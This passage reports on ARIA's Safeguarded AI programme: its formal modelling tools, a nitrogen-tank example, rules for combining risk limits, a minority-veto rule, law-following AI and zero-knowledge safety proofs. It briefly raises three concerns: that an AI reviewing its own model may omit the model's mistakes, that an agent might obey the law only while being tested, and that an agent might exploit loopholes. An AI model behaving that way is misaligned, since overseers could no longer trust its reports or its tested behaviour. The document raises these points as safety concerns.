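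Obsidian Systems' *Geolog*, an early prototype, shows part of the idea at work. According to its documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote essentially all of it. Its main example is a Petri net in which one transition moves a token from A to B, and another takes a token from both A and B and puts one in C. When asked whether two tokens in A can produce one in C, the prototype stores a record of the solution rather than just a "yes". The solution moves one token to B and then fires the second transition. The prototype's rules check that the record accounts for every token the transitions use or produce. The documented examples show the chase creating and merging elements, but none shows it branching.

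By April 2026 the team also had a compiler that translated rules into a simpler form, and Obsidian had a basic web application for trying them out. Formats for storing data on disk and sending it over a network were still planned, as were experiments with rechecking only what had changed. Fast proof checking inside a shared database, the feature that would most distinguish geolog from Lean, had therefore not yet been built.

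Alifib, a smaller tool built on a related principle, already runs in a browser. In this experimental proof assistant, described in Ink & Switch's *ARIA SgAI Notebook* (2026), programs are diagrams, and the run of a program is another diagram with one more dimension. Users can therefore store, check or compute with a run just as they can with a program.

### Why people should read specifications

If a trusted checker accepts a proof, people don't need to read the proof itself, but they still need to read the statement it proves and the assumptions behind it. ARIA wants TA1.3 to direct human attention to that statement and those assumptions.

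A factory might specify that its liquid nitrogen tank must never overfill. A controller that never orders a delivery satisfies this specification, and a computer could easily prove it. The tank would then run dry and production would stop. Better proof checking would not catch the mistake in the specification, but a plant manager would probably notice it as soon as the software showed the tank running dry.

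Elicitation, the first part of TA1.3's work, means helping people state knowledge and goals they may never have written down. HASH, the company that leads TA1.3, has some experience of how hard this is. ARIA reports that, for a separate project in the programme, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. In *HASH* (2026), ARIA's interview with two of the company's leaders, founder Dei Vilkinsons said that a process that looks like ten steps may turn out to have 50, with 20 branches. Chief technology officer Ciaran Morinan added that colleagues could talk for some time before finding that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

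Authoring turns this knowledge into formal models and specifications. People and AI systems should be able to translate between ordinary language and formal text, or between text and diagrams. Auditing then looks for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples like the dry tank. Run-time monitoring continues the audit after deployment. If the nitrogen evaporated faster than the model allowed, the interface should warn staff that the proof might no longer apply. Since 2026 ARIA has also wanted interfaces that show people which of the agents' decisions most need their attention, and how the agents reached each one.

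HASH uses AI both to write models and to review them. This saves time, but if a reviewer asks the AI that wrote a model to explain it, the explanation may leave out the model's mistakes. Counterexamples and simulated runs are a better safeguard, because a domain expert can judge them without relying on the AI's explanation.

### The eight projects

The teams' own pages confirm five of the eight projects. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* lists HASH, the University of Michigan's Future of Programming Lab and the Topos Institute as fellow teams. Obsidian Systems' *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier* describes several years of work for ARIA.

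| Function | Team | Part | Software | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building formal models together | Topos Institute | TA1.2 | CatColab | Running web application |
| Storing facts and applying rules | Obsidian Systems | TA1.2 | geolog, with other teams | Prototype and compiler in April 2026 |
| Sharing documents and tools | Ink & Switch | TA1.3 | GAIOS | Internal testing in late 2025 |
| Writing programs with type checking | University of Michigan | TA1.3 | Hazel | Research software |
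| Helping people understand models | HASH | TA1.3 | UHURA, Petrinaut | Petrinaut is public; further interfaces are in design |

A third-party list of grants includes three more TA1.2 projects: Adjoint Labs, Zeroth Research with the Italian institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, and Hellas AI with University College London. It also names Obsidian Systems as TA1.2's coordinator and the University of Cambridge as Ink & Switch's partner. It dates the awards to before ARIA opened the call, so these details may be unreliable.

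GAIOS is meant to bring the others together. It grew out of Patchwork, a collaborative workspace from the research lab Ink & Switch. The lab has already shown CatColab running inside Patchwork. Its Automerge software tracks versions and combines edits from different copies of a document. Keyhive, the lab's access system, gives users digital permissions for particular documents, and other computers can check those permissions without contacting a central server.

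Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* explains that in late 2025 the first integration of Keyhive controlled access to every GAIOS document on the network. It did not yet provide end-to-end encryption or properly handle backdated changes from someone who had lost access. Without a central clock, other copies of a document have no simple way to distinguish such changes from legitimate ones that arrived late. This gap is serious for a safety model because a backdated edit could alter an assumption on which many proofs depend.

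Petrinaut, HASH's editor and simulator for Petri nets, is the easiest tool to try. In one of its examples, a supplier refills a customer's nitrogen tank with 12 units whenever the level falls to 15. If the supplier instead delivers after every 8 units the customer uses, the tank can run dry before the customer has used another 8, because some nitrogen evaporates. The model then stops for good, with an empty tank and no order on its way. When a net has finitely many states, a computer can find such a deadlock, or prove that none exists, by listing every state the net can reach.

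Adding time to the model reveals other risks. When two sites share a tanker, the busier one may reach its reorder level just after the tanker leaves for the other. The tanker takes about 19 hours on average to get there, return and make the next delivery, but the busier site's remaining 16 units last only about 17 hours. HASH can estimate by simulation how often this happens. But a computer can't list every state of a model that contains continuous quantities such as pressure, and HASH acknowledges that extending formal guarantees to these models is an open research problem. Petrinaut helps people build and examine the kind of model the programme needs, but it can't yet supply the formal proofs.

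The programme's GitHub repository lists Petrinaut and two small utilities for software developers as published. Designs are in progress for eliciting specifications, joining Petri nets and comparing versions of them.

The tools don't yet share a backend. The geolog team hoped that Petrinaut would use geolog directly, but in September 2026 HASH described Petrinaut as part of its own data platform. HASH had argued in May that this platform, which includes a graph database and a query language, closely matched ARIA's new requirements. The overlap gives the programme a fallback if geolog is late, but it could also leave the programme with two incompatible systems.

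### The 12-month review

ARIA planned to decide after 12 months, around June 2026, whether each team should continue. To pass, TA1.2 teams had to work out and define the requirements for implementing the theorists' language, and TA1.3 teams had to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. Neither test required a finished product. The timing was awkward for TA1.2 because the theorists were not due to deliver their definition of the language until September.

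Cancelling the machine-learning area also removed one of TA1.2's final measures of success, how well the backend served the training of AI models. TA1.3's main measure, reviews by the programme's other teams, still makes sense.

ARIA's programme page does not give the results of the review. HASH very probably passed, since it was planning another year of work on UHURA in late June and still led TA1.3 in September. Ink & Switch was hosting the programme's notebook in September, which suggests it also continued. In an application for separate funding, Ink & Switch had said the programme would likely miss some of its goals, but it expected geolog and GAIOS to be useful to others even if that happened.

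## How does TA1.4 address who decides what is safe enough?

The certificate for the rainwater tank proves that the chance of an overflow within a day is below 1 in 400. It doesn't show why the limit should be 1 in 400 rather than 1 in 40,000. A stricter limit might require a bigger tank or waste more water, so the people who pay for the water and the people who live downhill may want different limits.

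AI developers now mostly choose such limits themselves. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have set their thresholds for dangerous capabilities ad hoc, with little justification, and differ in which categories of risk they cover. The question of when a frontier system's total risk is acceptable is underdeveloped, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

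### What ARIA asked for

Dalrymple included this work partly because the programme itself would create a danger. According to ARIA's 2024 thesis, an AI could provably obey a specification that the people it affects had too little say in. TA1.4's task therefore included procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with each deployment, release or publication.

In its £3.4m call, ARIA listed five problem areas:

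- helping representative groups discuss specifications and acceptable risks
- finding mathematical compromises where people's goals or risk tolerances remain irreconcilable
- giving society ways to state which risks it accepts and to hold the operators of AI systems to account
- designing decision procedures for AI developers, especially for releases or experiments that could leak powerful malware
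- sharing the gains from automation and protecting people who lose by it, perhaps through insurance for particular occupations.

ARIA would judge projects by how much they influenced Safeguarded AI systems, including after the programme ended. It expected four kinds of output to have this influence. Mathematical theories could serve as targets for training AI to verify safety. Algorithms could go into the TA1.2 and TA1.3 software. AI developers could write decision procedures into their bylaws, and philosophical or strategic insights could change how people make decisions about these systems.

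ARIA chose six teams, and its older programme page gives their project titles but no results. At least two of the teams, led by Markus Brill and Cullen O'Keefe, have since published work that credits ARIA's support.

### Risk curves

A single limit on accidents treats a flooded garden the same as a flooded village. Engineers in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation avoid this with societal risk curves, also called F-N curves. For each number of deaths *N*, the curve gives the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people.

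Suppose a society accepts an accident with at least one death once in 1,000 years, at least ten deaths once in 10,000 years, and at least 100 deaths once in 100,000 years. These limits follow the curve *F* = 10^−3/*N*, where *F* is the number of accidents per year with at least *N* deaths. A steeper curve, *F* = 10^−3/*N*², allows an accident with at least 100 deaths only once in ten million years. Adding up *F* for every *N* gives the expected number of deaths per year. If no accident can kill more than 1,000 people, the first curve allows about 0.0075 deaths a year and the second about 0.0016. Choosing between them means deciding how much worse one accident with 100 deaths is than 100 accidents with one death each.

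ARIA wants to adapt these curves to high-stakes AI. They suit formal verification because each point on a curve is a limit on probability, which a certificate can address. But they leave out who bears the risk, so a plant could stay under the curve while putting nearly all the danger on one household. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between societal and individual risk to Chauncey Starr, an early risk researcher, and notes that the two often conflict.

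### Turning three limits into one

Suppose three groups have to agree on a limit for the yearly probability of a serious accident at a plant. One would accept 10^−3, another 10^−4 and the most cautious 10^−6.

| Rule | Resulting limit | Whom it favours | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest group decides | 10^−6 | The most cautious group | Demand a limit of zero to stop the project |
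| Median | 10^−4 | The group in the middle | Change how people are divided into groups |
| Mean | 3.7 × 10^−4 | The most lenient group | Exaggerate how much risk is acceptable |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 × 10^−5 | Cautious groups, compared with the ordinary mean | Exaggerate how little risk is acceptable |

The choice of rule changes the specification by a factor of almost 370, even if every group's views stay the same. Under the mean, the lenient group can get the 10^−3 it wants by claiming to accept 2.9 × 10^−3. The cautious group can barely counter this, since even demanding zero would lower the mean of the three true limits by less than 0.1 per cent. Under the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three limits multiplied together, the cautious group can get the 10^−6 it wants by demanding 10^−11.

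The cautious group can't lower the median by exaggerating. If it demands 10^−12, the result is still 10^−4. But if the group consists of three villages and the organisers count each separately, the median falls to 10^−6. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people should also decide democratically how much weight each group gets, for instance through a council advised by experts. That is sensible, but it leaves open who chooses the council.

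Real specifications are harder because they involve more than one number. A plan for a power grid affects blackouts, bills and emissions, and people may rank the possible plans in any order. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains why Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the 1950s, is relevant. The theorem shows that with three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how people rank those two must always follow one person's ranking.

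### A veto for minorities

Brill's project, which ARIA lists at the University of Warwick, belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options society should rule out, and leave the choice among the rest for later. Each voter says how much she values every option and which ones she finds acceptable.

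They propose three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Their preferred rule for the first two is the approval-weighted veto core. A group can block an option that all its members find unacceptable if

(size of the group) ÷ (number of people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of all options that every member prefers to it).

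Suppose 100 people consider ten plans for running the tank. Seventy accept plan X, while the 30 who live downhill do not. The left side is 30/70, or about 0.43. If all 30 agree that at least six of the ten plans are better than X, the right side is at most 0.4 and they can block it. If they agree on only five, the right side is 0.5 and they cannot. The rule also protects majorities, because the left side is above 1 whenever more people reject a plan than accept it, and the plan then always fails.

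Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including one of 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical prompt and another of 60 cases based on a survey about who should receive a donated kidney. Simple majority approval let through options that a minority could have blocked under a proportional veto in 50 of the 319 cases and 37 of the 60. The proportional veto on its own let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted in 52 of the 319 cases and all 60 kidney cases. The approval-weighted rule avoids both faults by design.

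The rule still let through inferior options. In 175 of the 319 cases, at least one option had everyone's approval, yet in most of these the rule also passed options that some people rejected. A further step that compares options in pairs removes the inferior ones. In the kidney cases, though, that step left about one option out of 100, which makes the later choice almost meaningless.

Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful. The formula also lets whoever writes the list of options influence the result. If the 30 people downhill consider X the worst of the ten plans, they can easily block it. But if someone adds ten plans that they like even less, they prefer only nine of 20 plans to X, the right side of the formula rises to 0.55, and X survives. Listing every possible risk limit would prevent this padding, but the result would then depend on whether the scale had equal steps or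 equal ratios. Dong and colleagues also leave open how to compute the full set of acceptable options on a continuous scale.

### Deliberation and models of society

Voting rules take people's opinions as given, but opinions about risk often change once people understand the numbers. Someone who thinks a daily limit of 1 in 400 is strict might reconsider on learning that a tank running at that limit would overflow about once every 13 months. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on the deliberation that should produce AI specifications and the infrastructure needed to support it. In its call, ARIA pointed applicants to earlier work of this kind, including Polis, a tool for mapping opinions in large groups. How much such a process matters depends on whether anyone has to follow its conclusions. Bachmann and colleagues cite a framework that grades participation from minimal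 consultation to substantive collective control.

The project led by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute aims to build a research field around better formal models of society. A limit of 10^−4 shows what someone will accept but not why. One resident may choose it out of fear for a child, and another to keep insurance premiums down. A flood wall around the school might satisfy only the first. Including their reasons in a model could reveal compromises that a list of numbers would not.

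### Using the law as a specification

O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, starts from rules that societies have already agreed on. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

With ARIA's support, the institute brought more than 40 scholars to Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the idea. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that law is a better constraint than moral principles because democratic institutions make it, it comes from a small set of recognised texts, it is usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. They consider the case strongest for governments, because officials who break the law are often hard to sue or prosecute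 and fear of prison does not restrain an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for government AI agents that are not constrained to follow the law.

Participants raised several objections. People accept speed limits partly because the police don't enforce them perfectly, and agents that never broke a rule could give obscure laws effects that lawmakers didn't intend. Treating the agent as the one with legal duties could also draw attention away from its developer. Others doubted that it would be fair to give an agent duties without any rights, such as a right to appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues concede this last point but think agents would need far fewer rights than people.

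In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises the more basic objection that an agent following the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one following its spirit has to work out what the law is for. That brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. Hernandez Delgado also warns that an agent might obey the law only while being tested.

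The workshop report contains a partial answer to the first point, though not as a direct reply. An agent could predict how a court would rule, which would leave the final word on what the law means to the court. Prediction works best where there are many similar cases. It doesn't address the second point, because an agent can predict a ruling correctly and still ignore it.

The law also often requires only "reasonable" care, which leaves the acceptable level of risk open. One proposal in the workshop report would set a numerical limit by treating an AI's behaviour as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AIs doing the same thing. A proof checker could use such a limit if someone collected the accident figures. A related proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, would have agents refuse actions that breach a designated treaty.

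### Proving safety without revealing secrets

A company may want a regulator to accept its safety certificate without seeing its controller, and a grid operator may not want to publish a model that shows where the grid is weakest. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham are working on privacy-preserving safety verification with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Giacobbe also leads a TA1.1 project on certificates.

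A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A classic version uses a map. Cryptographers can turn the question "does a valid certificate exist?" into a map that someone can colour with three colours, with no two neighbours alike, only if the answer is yes. The company uses its certificate to find such a colouring, and then repeats three steps:

1. It randomly swaps the three colours throughout the map and covers every region.
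2. The regulator picks one border.
3. The company uncovers the two regions on either side, which must have different colours.

The regulator sees only a random pair of different colours each round, so it learns nothing about the certificate. If the company is bluffing, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, each round has at least a 1 per cent chance of exposing the bluff. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that the bluff goes undetected is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Practical systems use much shorter proofs that don't need this back-and-forth.

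The regulator also has to know that the proof is about the system in use. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the controller and prove its claim about the program that has that fingerprint. Secure hardware would then report the fingerprint of the program that is running. ARIA's May 2026 thesis suggests that confidential computing and supply-chain security could help with problems like this.

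Secrecy is riskier for the world model than for the controller. Hiding the controller does little harm if the proof is sound, but a hidden world model could be built on the assumption that storms never happen. People would then know only that the system is safe under assumptions they can't inspect. If the world model is too sensitive to publish, independent auditors would still need access to it.

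### After the machine-learning area

The 2025 redirection did the most damage to work meant for the planned machine-learning organisation. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations leads a project on using AI in the governance of advanced AI research organisations, and the planned organisation would have been an obvious first user. In 2024 ARIA wanted a diverse board to control the organisation's releases and publications, with the sole mission of ensuring that AI's expected benefits substantially exceeded its risks. ARIA suggested in the TA1.4 call that Creators could stress-test the governance structures applicants proposed.

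According to ARIA's funding page, up to five teams had funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The cancellation, about eight months after TA1.4's planned start, left no organisation to adopt the bylaws and no ARIA-funded training effort to use the mathematical theories. The call had also mentioned similar research organisations, so existing AI companies could still take up the governance work. But ARIA could have made good governance a condition of an £18m grant, and it has no such leverage over those companies. The work on voting, deliberation, law and privacy depended much less on the cancelled area.

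The May 2026 thesis reduces the five problem areas to three main concerns. The first, kept from the original five, is combining people's preferences, which now includes cases where information about those preferences is incomplete. The second, "stewardship", covers governance and the sharing of benefits. The third, which is new, is how organisations can pass proofs to one another without losing trust or privacy.

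ARIA had also planned a £1m second phase to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI on society, with a call expected around late 2026. The call had not appeared on ARIA's funding page by June 2026. The May thesis describes TA1 as "fully funded" but doesn't mention the £1m, so it is unclear whether ARIA still intends to spend it this way. Even if ARIA publishes the call on schedule, the new teams will have only about a year before the programme ends.
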